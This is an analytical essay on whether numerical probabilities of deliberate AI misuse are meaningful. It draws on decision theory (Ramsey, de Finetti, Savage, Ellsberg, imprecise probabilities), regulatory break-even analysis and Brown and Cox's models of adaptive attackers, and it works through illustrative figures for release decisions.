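# Whether numerical probabilities of deliberate AI misuse are meaningful

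## What a probability of misuse would have to mean

Before an AI company releases a new model, it has to judge whether someone will use it to do serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or an attack with a pathogen. Deliberate misuse means intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, with the system working as designed. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether to express its likelihood as a number. Supporters point out that aviation and nuclear regulators already set numerical limits on risk, and that any decision to release a model implies some view of how likely harm is. Opponents reply that a single number misleads because attackers choose what to do and the worst attacks have no precedent. They would rather set limits on what a model can do, or rely on qualitative judgement.

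Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that a company releasing a model could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. They offer the figure as an illustration, not an estimate. What would someone who gave it as an estimate be claiming?

### What the 0.01% leaves open

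The 0.01% increase could be absolute or relative. Suppose that without the model the chance of anyone acquiring a biological weapon in a given year is 0.02% (an invented figure). An absolute increase would raise the chance to 0.03%, an added risk of 1 in 10,000. A relative increase would add a risk of 1 in 50 million, which is 5,000 times smaller. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the absolute increase because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

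The 0.02% in this example is the baseline risk, meaning the risk that would exist without the AI system in question. This baseline is hard to define because rival companies may already sell models that give similar help, and an analyst has to decide whether to include them. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in also counting models that competitors are about to release, since each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

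The figure also needs a period, a place and a rule about causes. A group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a twelve-month period would miss it, though it would suit the business calendar. Harm could occur anywhere in the world, so the figure probably has to cover the whole world. For causes, the law has a "but-for" test, under which a harm counts only if it would not have occurred without the model. A group that would have succeeded with textbooks alone does not count. Acquiring a weapon and using one are also different events, so the definition has to state which is meant.

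A fully specified claim might be that, in an average year over the next five years, the chance that some group somewhere acquires a biological weapon is 0.01 percentage points higher if the company releases this model than if it does not, assuming all existing rival models are available in both cases. This wording is clumsy, but it is specific enough that two people who disagree about the claim are disagreeing about the same thing.

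### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A manufacturer can estimate a valve's failure rate by running 10,000 valves on a test rig for a thousand hours and counting the failures. This works because the valves are nearly identical and the conditions repeat. Nobody can do this with terrorist groups, because the groups differ from one another, no one can put a group in the same situation repeatedly, and no instrument measures intent. A group may also change its plans once it learns what its opponents expect.

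How much this matters depends on what one means by a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers several answers, two of which are central to the dispute about misuse. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class in which an event happens. This fits valves well but not a first-of-its-kind attack, because one case (or none) gives no useful share. It also requires choosing a class. An analyst could count all groups that ever sought a biological weapon, only those with a trained microbiologist, or only those active since capable chatbots became available, and each class would give a different frequency. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. By that standard the 0.01% figure is meaningless,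 and no evidence could make it true or false.

Von Mises's standard is very strict, though. He defined probabilities over infinite sequences of trials, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the phrase "probability of death" would have no meaning for a million people, just as it has none for one person. Yet people attach probabilities to elections and championship games, which happen once, and seem to understand each other when they do.

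On the subjective reading, a probability is a number expressing how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Bruno de Finetti tied the number to a betting price. Suppose a ticket pays $10,000 if some group acquires a biological weapon this year. Someone who thinks the ticket's fair price is $2 without the model's release and $3 with it has asserted the 0.01-point increase. Bets on catastrophes have a known problem, which is that the winner might not be able to use the money, but the probability is based on the price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. A person may also be willing to buy the ticket at $1 but sell it only at $10. Philosophers describe that state of mind with an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of one figure.

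The subjective reading allows a one-off event to have a probability. Its main requirement is that a person's numbers be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. If they don't, an opponent could sell that person a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This requirement is weak, because one analyst can say 5% and another 0.0001%, and both can be coherent. The subjective reading therefore gives the number a meaning but doesn't give anyone a reason to trust it.

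In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated three kinds of probability. People can calculate the odds of a die from its symmetry, and insurers can find the share of buildings that burn by collecting records. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other for a table of similar cases. Knight thought it "manifestly meaningless" to speak of calculating or empirically determining the probability of error in such a decision. He called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". Sceptics about misuse probabilities are in effect arguing that misuse is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

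But Knight thought the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty was one of degree, and that a judgement with no basis of comparison at all probably never occurs. He insisted that the manufacturer still forms a probability judgement and acts on it. In a single case, Knight wrote, "there is no difference for conduct" between the two. The practical advantage of measurable risk comes from pooling, which lets an insurer with thousands of houses turn fires into a predictable yearly cost. Pooling would do little for a company or a government facing one catastrophic attack.

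A more recent term that overlaps somewhat, deep uncertainty, describes a state in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. The DMDU Society, an association that studies decisions under such conditions, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research institute RAND, both add disagreement about how much the possible outcomes matter. The definition is useful because it separates disagreement about the model from disagreement about the probabilities. Two biosecurity experts might agree on how an attack would unfold and differ only on the numbers. Or they might disagree about how it would unfold, with one believing that would-be attackers lack written instructions and the other believing that they lack laboratory skill. Averaging their two numbers would hide this second kind of disagreement.

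### Attempts, success and harm

Analysts can make the number less mysterious by breaking it up. A common split is

expected harm per year = attempt rate × success probability × harm per successful attack.

The attempt rate is how many attacks of a given kind people try in a given period. The success probability is the chance that an attempted attack causes the intended harm.

Suppose criminals in one country try to shut down hospital computer systems 20 times a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Then a company releases a model that writes better malicious code. Attempts rise to 30 and the success probability to 12%, which raises the expected loss to $18 million. The $8 million difference is the model's uplift, the increase in attackers' attempts, success or damage that an AI system causes over the baseline. If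 attempts had stayed at 20, the loss would have risen only to $12 million, so the other $6 million comes from more people deciding to try.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which AI assistance reduces the expertise and time each step requires and so can raise both the frequency of attacks and the share that succeed.

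Of the three factors, the attempt rate depends most directly on intent. Researchers can study success probability, at least in part, by giving some volunteers access to a model and others only ordinary tools, and comparing how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in task. No such experiment shows how many people want to attack a hospital. (Intent affects the other factors too, since attackers pick their targets and methods, and critics of the formula make much of this.)

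The split also shows that different changes can produce the same overall figure. If someone makes a serious attempt to acquire a biological weapon once every 50 years, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the yearly chance that someone acquires one is about 0.02%, as before. If the model raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the yearly chance rises by 0.01 percentage points. It rises by the same amount if the model instead draws in more people, so that attempts increase from two a century to three. A laboratory study could detect the first change but not the second. And if the true attempt rate is one every five years, the same increase in the chance of success adds 0.1 points, ten times as much, even though the model is the same.

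Companies and governments each also have only part of the knowledge needed to fill in the factors, so neither can produce a good estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors exist, what they are capable of and what motivates them.

### Numbers as limits

An estimate leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for when an organisation may take a risk. The rule need not contain a number. For example, a criterion that came from British safety law requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

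A risk threshold defines how much risk is acceptable in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite two examples. The US aviation regulator's guidance is that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

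The 0.01% figure, or 1 in 10,000, can't be compared directly with the nuclear limits, because those concern the death of a single person and a biological weapon could kill thousands. For events that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. So even regulators who are comfortable with numbers disagree by a factor of up to 100,000 about where to set the limit.

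The engineering figures come from models rather than simple counts. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years, and no manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long. Ziosi and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers model accidents by working backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it and forwards from each fault to its possible results. These figures differ from a misuse probability because engineers can test many of the inputs on a rig.

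A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. For example, a company might have to strengthen its protections once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Koessler and colleagues class capability thresholds as another kind of risk acceptance criterion. AI developers currently use mostly this kind, which is attractive because a company can test what a model does without knowing anything about terrorists. For the same reason, a capability threshold does not include the likelihood of misuse, and a model would cross it even if nobody wanted to misuse the model.

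### Four tests of a meaningful number

To be meaningful, a probability must be more than coherent. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose criteria the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts as a starting point, required that there be some way, at least in principle, to find out what a probability is, and that it serve as a guide to life. For decisions about releasing AI models, these two requirements become four tests.

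The event must be defined clearly enough that two people with a full record of what happened could agree on whether it occurred. The bare 0.01% fails this test. The longer version given earlier does better, but after a real attack investigators might never establish whether the attackers could have carried it out without the model. The definition must also specify which harms the probability covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. Someone who compared the two limits and missed the change of scope would think the rule had become three times laxer.

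A meaningful probability of misuse must change with the evidence, and someone must be able to check it. If testers find that a model cannot help a novice past a failed laboratory step, the estimate should fall. If an assessor cannot name any finding that would change the estimate, it expresses only a feeling. Checking the estimate is harder, because a year without an attack is almost equally likely whether the annual probability is 0.02% or 0.03%, and telling the two apart by counting attacks would take tens of thousands of years of records. Researchers therefore have to check it indirectly, by testing the separate factors in the estimate or by measuring the assessor's calibration on questions that resolve sooner. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

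Competent assessors' estimates must be close enough to lead to the same decision, and how close that is depends on where the limits are. Under the UK nuclear limits, assessors who estimate 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20 million would make the same decision, despite differing tenfold. Assessors who estimate 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000 also differ tenfold, but the first would forbid the activity and the second would allow it with precautions. Agreement alone proves little, since assessors who have all read the same papers may share the same mistake.

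Finally, using the number must lead to better decisions than the alternatives would. It could easily lead to worse ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and Koessler and colleagues expect that a company with a numerical limit to meet will be tempted to produce a low estimate. But a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological attacks without noticing, because the two thresholds have no common unit. A rough probability might expose that mismatch even if it is wrong by a factor of three. The number should therefore be compared with the rule the company would otherwise have followed, which would rarely meet the standards people apply to the number.

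## The argument that every decision implies a probability

A company that declines to estimate the likelihood of misuse still has to release its model or hold it back. Koessler and colleagues write that companies making such decisions necessarily accept some level of risk. Supporters of numerical estimates go further, arguing that with either choice the company acts as though the probability of harm were above or below a particular figure, so it may as well state the figure and let others check it. This argument goes back to attempts in the 1920s to measure belief from people's actions.

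### Bets and sure losses

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wanted a measure of belief that did not depend on how strongly people feel. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he imagined reaching a crossroads. He thinks he knows the right road, and he can see someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. The less confident he is, the further he will walk to ask. Suppose that the wrong road would cost him 100 minutes, and that he would go 10 minutes out of his way to ask but no more (the figures are invented). At that distance the cost of asking equals the time he expects to save:

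10 minutes = probability of being wrong × 100 minutes.

His probability of being wrong is therefore 10%, even if he has never thought of that number. Ramsey believed that people make bets like this all the time. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run.

Ramsey's 1926 essay treated the result as a psychological measurement. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On the later reading, the 10% is the figure that makes the walker's behaviour fit the theory, and it need not describe anything in his head.

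Bruno de Finetti used betting prices to show why a person's probabilities have to fit together. Suppose an analyst thinks $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital this year, and $80 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if nobody does. An opponent sells her both tickets for $110. Exactly one will pay, so she gets $100 and loses $10 whatever happens. If her prices added up to less than $100, the opponent could profit by buying both tickets from her instead. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the prices add up to exactly $100. This corresponds to the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1.

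This works only because the analyst has to buy and sell at the same price. If she could set a wide enough gap between her buying and selling prices for both tickets, she could refuse the opponent's trades, and nobody could force a loss on her. Supporters of the argument reply that a company deciding on a release can't refuse to bet, because holding the model back is also a bet that gives up whatever good the release would have done.

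### What Savage assumed and proved

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the argument its most general form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act by listing its outcome in every possible state of the world. Releasing a model, for example, might bring $2 billion in benefits if nobody misuses it and a disaster if somebody does. Savage imagined a person who can rank any two acts, and he assumed nothing about that person's probabilities.

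He then placed conditions on the ranking. It must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must also obey the sure-thing principle, under which a person comparing two acts ignores any state in which both acts have the same outcome. If two safeguards work equally well against novices, a company choosing between them should look only at how they perform against experts. Other conditions require that an outcome be worth the same in every state, and that the choice of which event to bet on not change with the size of the prize. A final, technical condition requires that the person be able to divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, for instance by imagining long runs of coin tosses.

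Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks acts as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and preferred the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits their ranking, and only one set of utilities does, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

Savage derives exact probabilities from preferences alone, but he needs an enormous number of preferences, including preferences between hypothetical bets on coin tosses that nobody will ever offer. A single release decision supplies only one preference. The probabilities are also unique only if outcomes are worth the same in every state. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to someone after a pandemic as before. That person would pay about half as much for a ticket that pays out only in a pandemic, and an observer who missed this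 would mistake a 2% belief for a 1% belief.

### A release worth $2 billion

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $2 billion more than holding it back, leaving misuse aside, and that an attack using the model would cost $500 billion. Let *p* be the probability that the release adds. Then

expected gain from release = $2 billion − *p* × $500 billion.

The gain is positive only if *p* is below 2/500, or 0.4%. This is the break-even probability, at which a decision's expected cost equals its expected benefit. A company that maximises expected value and accepts these stakes can release the model only if it puts the added probability below 0.4%.

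The release does not show how far below the threshold the company's estimate is. A company that believes the probability is 0.3% and one that believes it is one in a billion would both go ahead. More decisions can narrow the range, just as the maximum distance the walker would go to reach the stranger reveals more about the walker's belief than a single yes or no. Suppose the company also spends $100 million on a safeguard that it expects to halve the risk. The safeguard is worth buying only if half of *p* × $500 billion exceeds $100 million, so *p* must be above 0.04%. For the release to be worthwhile with the safeguard in place, *p* (the risk before halving) must be below 0.76%. Together, the decisions put the company's belief between 0.04% and 0.76%, provided that it bought the safeguard to reduce expected harm and not because its lawyers or customers insisted.

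All of this depends on knowing the stakes as the company sees them. Most of the $500 billion would fall on people outside the company. If the company counts only its own losses, and could lose at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its break-even probability is 10%. A government that regarded the attack as four times as bad as its monetary cost, because of the deaths and panic, would have a break-even probability of 0.1%. An observer who sees only the release cannot tell whether the company thinks misuse is unlikely or doesn't care much about it.

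Holding back is also ambiguous, because a company may just be waiting for information. Suppose it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.55%, which averages to 0.3%. Releasing now has an expected gain of $500 million. If another round of tests would show which figure is right, the company could release at 0.05%, with an expected gain of $1.75 billion, and hold back at 0.55%, with no gain. Waiting then has an expected value of $875 million, so the company should wait if the delay costs less than $375 million, even though its present estimate is below the break-even point of 0.4%.

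An assessor who can't give a single figure may still know enough to decide. Suppose she is confident only that *p* lies between 0.01% and 0.2%. The expected harm is then between $50 million and $1 billion, so release comes out ahead across the whole range, even though its ends differ by a factor of 20. If her range is 0.05% to 3%, the expected harm is between $250 million and $15 billion, and she can't decide from expected harm alone. The first range would also be too wide to decide from if the attack could cost $5 trillion, because the break-even probability would fall to 0.04%, which is inside that range.

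### Break-even analysis in homeland security

US agencies have used this method for years on rules whose benefits they cannot estimate. They calculate what a rule costs and ask how much good it would have to do to be worth the money. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, collected examples in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) and tried to work out when the method helps.

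One of his examples is a 2011 proposal by the Department of Homeland Security to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers can turn into an explosive. The department used the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City as its model attack. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, or about $1 billion, and added costs such as replacing the building, for a total of about $1.35 billion. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years, which is a break-even probability of about 7% a year.

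The department did not have to estimate the likelihood of a bombing to get this figure. But to decide whether the rule is a good idea, someone still has to judge how many such bombings would occur without it and how many of them it would stop. If it would stop half, the rule would be worthwhile only if about one bombing could be expected every seven years without it.

Even without that judgement, the method shows how often each rule must prevent an attack to break even. Sunstein lists a Coast Guard rule on readers for port workers' identity cards that would break even if it prevented one average attack every 130.9 years, and an air cargo screening rule that would have to prevent one every 2.6 years. The attacks in the two calculations differ in size, but an official who knew nothing else would want much better evidence for the cargo rule.

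Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied the method to the whole increase in US homeland-security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending cut the risk by 45%. For attacks that cost $100 million each, the number needed to justify the spending is

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 a year.

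That is more than four attacks a day that would have succeeded without the extra spending. Nobody believes this, so the spending isn't worthwhile for attacks of that size. For attacks like those of September 2001, which Mueller and Stewart estimate cost $200 billion, the same formula gives slightly less than one a year. For a nuclear bomb in New York that causes $5 trillion in losses, it gives one every 30 years, which a pessimist could find likely enough to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that someone with that fear should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism specifically.

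Their book also has a good example of the behaviour the argument is aimed at. In 2008 a rail company complained that the Transportation Security Administration had considered the consequences of an attack on a rail car but not its probability. The agency answered that it had not tried to quantify the overall reduction in risk because "risk is dynamic". It went ahead with the rule anyway, acting as though the reduction was worth the cost.

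Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when an agency can put a floor or a ceiling on the benefits. A rule against hand-held phones for commercial drivers cost $12.1 million a year and had to prevent two deaths a year to break even. The agency expected it to prevent more than two, and could point to research on drivers that had identified dialling and reaching for a phone as risky. Sunstein concedes that an agency that goes ahead with no floor, ceiling or comparable case is relying on a hunch or simply taking precautions, and he says this applies to protection against terrorism too.

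In his example of financial regulation, a rule to prevent a financial crisis might cost up to $5 billion, and estimates of the damage from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To justify a $5 billion cost, the rule would have to reduce the probability of a crisis by 3.3 percentage points at the low estimate of damage and by 0.01 points at the high one. That range is too wide for the break-even probability to guide anyone. Estimates of the damage from an AI-assisted pandemic could easily vary as much.

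Sunstein still defends the method in such cases because it makes an agency state the assumptions that would justify its decision, so others can test them as evidence comes in. Revesz's *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) welcomes the method as long as it doesn't divert attention and resources from measuring the benefits themselves. It could similarly distract an AI company from measuring the risk, since calculating the 0.4% limit takes an afternoon and finding out whether the risk is below it could take years.

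### Choices that no single probability fits

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) is the best-known challenge to the idea that choices reveal probabilities. In one of its examples, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
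| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer A to B and also D to C, choosing the bet with known odds each time. If these choices were based on probabilities, preferring A to B would mean thinking red more likely than black, and preferring D to C would mean thinking the reverse, so no single set of probabilities allows both. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair and should not affect the choice.

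A company with this attitude might accept a well-measured risk of 0.3% but refuse a badly understood risk that it also put at around 0.3%, even with the same stakes. An observer using the break-even formula would wrongly conclude from the refusal that the company thought the second risk was above 0.4%.

Savage's defenders regard Ellsberg's pattern as a mistake, like an error in arithmetic that people would want to correct once they saw it. They can also point out that it costs money. If someone chooses D and then learns that the ball is not yellow, she is left with a choice between red and black. If she still prefers red, she will pay to swap D for C, undoing her own choice, although she knew from the start that C and D pay the same if the ball is yellow.

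This is a fairly good argument that people should not choose as Ellsberg described. But Ellsberg found that some people stuck to their choices after thinking the conflict through, and an observer who wants to infer what a company believes has to start from how the company actually chooses.

Savage's requirement that a person can rank any two acts is also doubtful. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Suppose a company's directors cannot decide between releasing a model now and delaying it for a year. If they thought the options exactly equal, another $1 million in revenue from releasing now would make them choose release. It probably wouldn't, because they have no settled view of how the options compare.

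People can act without having a preference, which undermines the usual reply that the directors must still do something and that whatever they do reveals their preference. Sunstein borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser between choosing, which people do for reasons, and picking, which they do when their reasons don't favour any option. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has not shown that she prefers it. Sunstein thinks regulators may occasionally have to pick too, though he hopes such cases are very rare. If the directors pick, an observer cannot infer what they believe from the 0.4%.

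### The dispute over ranges

These objections suggest describing some beliefs with a range of probabilities. Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), built a theory on the gap between the highest price at which a person would buy a bet and the lowest price at which they would sell it. A person with such a gap can still avoid a sure loss, so the sure-loss argument supports ranges as well as single numbers.

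The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), objects that exact probabilities commit people to more definite opinions than their evidence supports. For a coin of unknown bias, an obvious way to get exact probabilities is to treat every bias as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But anyone who does this must also be 80% sure that the coin's long-run share of heads lies between 10% and 90%, and they have no evidence for that. Someone who estimates the rate of serious attempts at a biological attack at exactly 0.02 a year is in a similar position.

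Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues that a rational person should have exact probabilities rather than ranges. Elga considers two bets on some claim H, offered to a person one right after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact probability will accept at least one of them, because the first is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. Someone whose range for H is 10% to 80% will find that each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so most rules for acting on ranges permit her to refuse each. If she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5, even though her view of H stayed the same throughout.

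She could avoid refusing both bets by treating them as a package. Elga answers that by the time she considers the second bet, the first is in the past. If someone who was never offered the first bet may refuse the second, it is hard to see why she may not refuse it too. A defender of ranges can reply that people often have good reason to stick to a plan, and that a company can set one policy for a whole series of releases, which would stop it from refusing every offer in turn.

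I think Elga has found a real drawback of ranges, since someone who uses them has to coordinate decisions in a way that someone with exact probabilities does not. But his argument doesn't help in choosing the exact number. With the same evidence, a company could avoid that drawback by replacing a range of 0.05% to 3% with either 0.3% or 0.5%, but it would release the model at 0.3% and hold it back at 0.5%.

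Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people with a set of probabilities in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The person works out the expected utility of each act under every probability in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that a person will choose this way if their preferences meet a weaker version of the usual axioms and they like to hedge when the odds are unknown.

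The rule explains Ellsberg's pattern. The lowest possible chance of winning is one in three for A, zero for B, one in three for C and two in three for D, so the rule favors A over B and D over C. In the release example, if the company's range is 0.01% to 0.2%, the worst case is a $1 billion gain, so it releases. If the range is 0.05% to 3%, the worst case is a $13 billion loss, so it holds back. For a company that follows this rule, a release shows that its whole range is below 0.4%, but a refusal shows only that the top of its range is above 0.4%, and the rest of the range could be close to zero.

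The rule's weakness is that the decision depends entirely on the worst probability in the set. An assessor who lowers the top of her range from 3% to 0.3% reverses the decision, even if she thought 3% was barely possible. An assessor who refuses to rule out any probability will never approve a release. Holding back can also have a bad worst case, for example if customers move to a rival's less protected model, and the company would have to weigh that against the worst case of releasing. The possibility that an attacker will adapt to defences is a separate reason to plan for the worst case.

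### From the choice to the chooser

Supporters of the argument often fail to distinguish between the claims that an observer can infer a probability from a decision, that the people who made the decision believed that probability, and that they had good grounds for believing it. Each claim needs different evidence.

An observer can infer a probability from a decision only if the observer knows the stakes and the decision-maker maximises expected value. Even then, a single decision gives only an upper or lower bound on the probability. A company that follows a fixed rule, such as a capability threshold, is not maximising expected value, although critics say that a probability is implicit in such a rule.

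The people who made a decision may not believe the probability inferred from it. Suppose a board of five directors votes to release the model. Two think the added risk is 0.01%. One thinks it is 1% but expects an attack to cost only $50 billion. The other two never considered the risk and voted for release because the lawyers had approved it. The vote fits a probability below 0.4%, but only two directors believe the probability is that low. Similarly, Sunstein notes that government officials may have definite but conflicting views while the government as a whole can agree only on a range. On Ramsey's later reading, a probability that makes behaviour consistent need not be one that anybody has in mind.

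The 0.4% comes entirely from dividing $2 billion by $500 billion, so it isn't based on any information about attackers. If one company tests its model for six months and another doesn't test at all, but both release with the same stakes, the argument gives both the same limit. It therefore can't show that a probability of misuse meets the earlier criteria for being meaningful, which are that the estimate responds to evidence and that someone can check it.

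The argument can still reveal contradictions. If a company's own staff put the added risk of an attack at 1% and the company releases the model anyway, a regulator could ask which of three explanations applies: the company values the attack at less than $200 billion, it values the release at more than $5 billion, or it decided on some basis other than expected value.

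## The argument that adaptive and unprecedented threats defeat estimation

A company can work out its break-even probability without knowing anything about attackers, but it can't tell whether the actual risk is above or below that figure without judging what attackers will do. Some risk analysts think the usual ways of judging this can do more harm than good, because attackers watch their opponents and change their plans. Brown and Cox (2011) argue this with small numerical examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They wrote during a dispute over a US government assessment of bioterrorism risk, but their examples apply to any attacker who can learn.

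They criticize probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for nuclear reactors. In the version for terrorism, analysts again multiply three figures from experts: the probability of an attack (instead of the rate of attempts), the chance of success and the harm.

### Estimates that attackers can read

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. He carries out the third, and the two attacks the experts ranked highest have no chance of happening. Reordering the list doesn't help, since he will pick whichever attack comes third. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating.

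An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea which attack would work might trust the defenders' experts to know, and try whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then correctly predict his choice, even one produced by a random number generator. The experts might produce the same list in both examples, and whether it is right depends on how the attacker chooses.

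An AI developer could face both kinds of attacker. If it publishes a finding that its model is most useful for one type of fraud, some criminals will try that fraud first and others will assume the company is now watching for it.

Both examples assume that the attacker sees the estimate, but a company can keep its estimate private. They also assume that someone will attack, so the ranking affects only which attack he chooses. The experts could be wrong about the probability of every attack on the list and still be right about the total probability of an attack. A government dividing a protection budget needs the individual probabilities, but a company deciding whether to release a model mostly needs the total. Brown and Cox point out that a published assessment may encourage some attackers and deter others, so publication could make the total wrong too.

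They also describe an attacker who waits for a good moment. In an invented example, the chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as it reaches 20% waits a little over a day on average and succeeds 60% of the time, while one who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. An expert who doesn't know how patient the attacker is can't give a definite probability of success, even with perfect knowledge of the target. The same is true of AI misuse if a capable group is waiting for a better model, because few attempts this year would then be weak evidence about next year.

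### Two plans and a fixed budget

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can gather his own information. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker who wants only to succeed has the resources for one of two plans. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

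A conventional analyst notes that B is twice as likely to work, predicts that the attacker will choose it, and spends the whole budget defending against B. Whether this is right depends on what the attacker can learn before acting.

If the attacker can't learn much, he chooses B, so the probability of attack is 0 for A and 1 for B. Some research wouldn't change his choice. For example, if it would move his estimate for B to either 40% or 80%, and his estimate for A to either 25% or 35%, B would remain the better choice whatever he found.

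Suppose instead that he can find out for certain whether B would work, but can learn nothing about A. There is a 60% chance that he discovers B will work and goes ahead with it. There is a 40% chance that he discovers it won't, and he then falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The attack probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.6. Without any defence, the expected deaths are

(0.6 × 1,000,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000) = 720,000.

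Defending heavily against B saves 900,000 lives whenever he uses B, or 540,000 on average. Splitting the defence saves 800,000 whenever either plan succeeds, or 576,000 on average. The conventional advice therefore saves 36,000 fewer lives on average.

He might also be able to research both plans. Brown and Cox assume that he uses A if he finds it will work, which has a probability of 0.3, and B if he finds that only B will, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The remaining 28% of the time, neither will work and he stays at home.

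Brown and Cox print only the savings for research on B, but their inputs give the expected deaths in every case.

| Defence | Research on B only | No useful research | Research on both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 612,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 180,000 | 60,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 144,000 | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can research doesn't know which column applies. Brown and Cox call the collection of possible attack probabilities an uncertainty set and recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. That defence is the split one, with a worst expected loss of 144,000 deaths. The rule is related to maxmin expected utility, and its set of probabilities comes from what the attacker might know.

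### How much the example proves

A supporter of single probabilities can get the same answer. If the defender thinks the three columns equally likely, she splits, because splitting has an expected loss of 136,000 lives, compared with 194,000 for defending only against B. She should defend only against B if her probability that the attacker can't do useful research is above 37.5% when the alternative is research on B alone, or above about 77% when the alternative is research on both plans. The example refutes only analysts who predict the attacker's choice from their own information without assigning probabilities to what the attacker may learn.

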